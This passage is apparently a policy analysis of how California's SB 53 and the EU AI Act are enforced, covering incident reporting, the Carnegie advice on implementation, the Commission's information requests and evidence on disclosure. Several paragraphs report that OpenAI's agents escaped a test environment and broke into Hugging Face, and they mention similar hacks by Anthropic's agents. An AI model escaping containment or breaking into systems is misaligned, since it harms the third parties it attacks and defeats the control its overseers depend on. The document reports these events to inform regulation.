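California's law, SB 53, has no routine check of this kind. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. No penalty under the law seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Developers may have complied, violations may have gone unnoticed, or an investigation may be under way in private.

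In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could match the release to a promise using only public documents, but it could not settle what the promise meant, because OpenAI had written it and could say what it had intended.

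That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which probably explains the decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that the EU received a notification of the same hack under the AI Act. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without telling California about a hack this serious.

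*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill in 2024.

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about a test that a company skipped or a report it never filed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 protects. The law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices a missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The state's annual incident summaries are anonymised, so readers can't use them to check any one company.

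### Carnegie's advice on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It builds on the California Report's "trust but verify" idea and treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. California therefore has to decide early which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report also recommends that the state build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

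Better incident reporting seems the most urgent of these, since the state's rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack. More detailed frameworks would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about a few words. Verification is the hardest part, because SB 53 gives no official a routine right to examine the records behind a transparency report. The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, which provides a regular opportunity to change this.

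Some of the writers have since moved to organisations the advice affects. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another at Anthropic. Their experience probably makes the advice more practical, but legislators should also hear from people with no connection to the companies or the agency.

### The EU's first information requests

European regulators have gone further than California's because they can demand documents. Euractiv reports that in its August requests, the European Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft (including by an AI system), what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

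The Commission made its copyright requests after the simplest check, which is whether the document exists. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data and some had published none, so the Commission wrote to companies that had not posted the form or had ignored its informal questions. A missing summary is not always a breach, because the Act gives developers of models already on sale before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

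If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how a provider must give access for the Commission's own evaluations, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. These powers could let officials test claims that nobody outside the company could previously check.

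Staffing will limit how often the Commission can repeat developers' tests. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and developers release new models every few weeks. The Commission should pick a few important claims and thoroughly repeat the tests behind them, since a developer that doesn't know which claim will be checked next has a reason to be careful with all of them.

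The legal scope of these powers is also unsettled. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. They argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the Commission could ask about a model on sale but might have no power over an accident during the developer's testing of it. None of these requests seems to have led to a fine so far.

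### Does disclosure change what developers do?

Pressure to disclose can produce more disclosure. In 2024, every company that the Foundation Model Transparency Index had also scored in 2023 published new information, and companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports. Some companies later stopped cooperating, so the index's researchers had to search for the information themselves. A voluntary index can apparently lead a company to publish only while the company cares about its score.

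Legal deadlines may have had a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Over the same period, the first four weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Competition is probably the main reason, but companies also have reason to promise less when their frameworks are enforceable. Legislators should therefore not treat a fuller framework as a sign of a safer company.

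The best evidence that publishing audit results can improve an AI product comes from face recognition. In a 2018 audit, researchers named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, whose software often misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for their 2019 paper *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

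That comparison isn't an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies may already have had better software on the way. Being named still probably mattered, given the size and timing of the change. The fault was unusually easy to act on, because anyone could repeat the test, the result was simple enough for a headline, and the companies could fix the problem by retraining their software. A published estimate of catastrophic risk has none of these advantages. Outside AI, more honest audits reduced pollution in the Gujarat experiment, but the regulator there was already shutting off water and power to the worst offenders.

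Nobody has yet shown that a disclosure law made a frontier-model developer delay a release, add a safeguard or run a test it would otherwise have skipped. This will be hard to show because the same few companies fall under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so researchers have no comparison group. Regulators could collect better evidence by asking each developer to list the releases it postponed or changed because of a test result or an outside reviewer's finding, and checking a sample of the entries against dated internal records.
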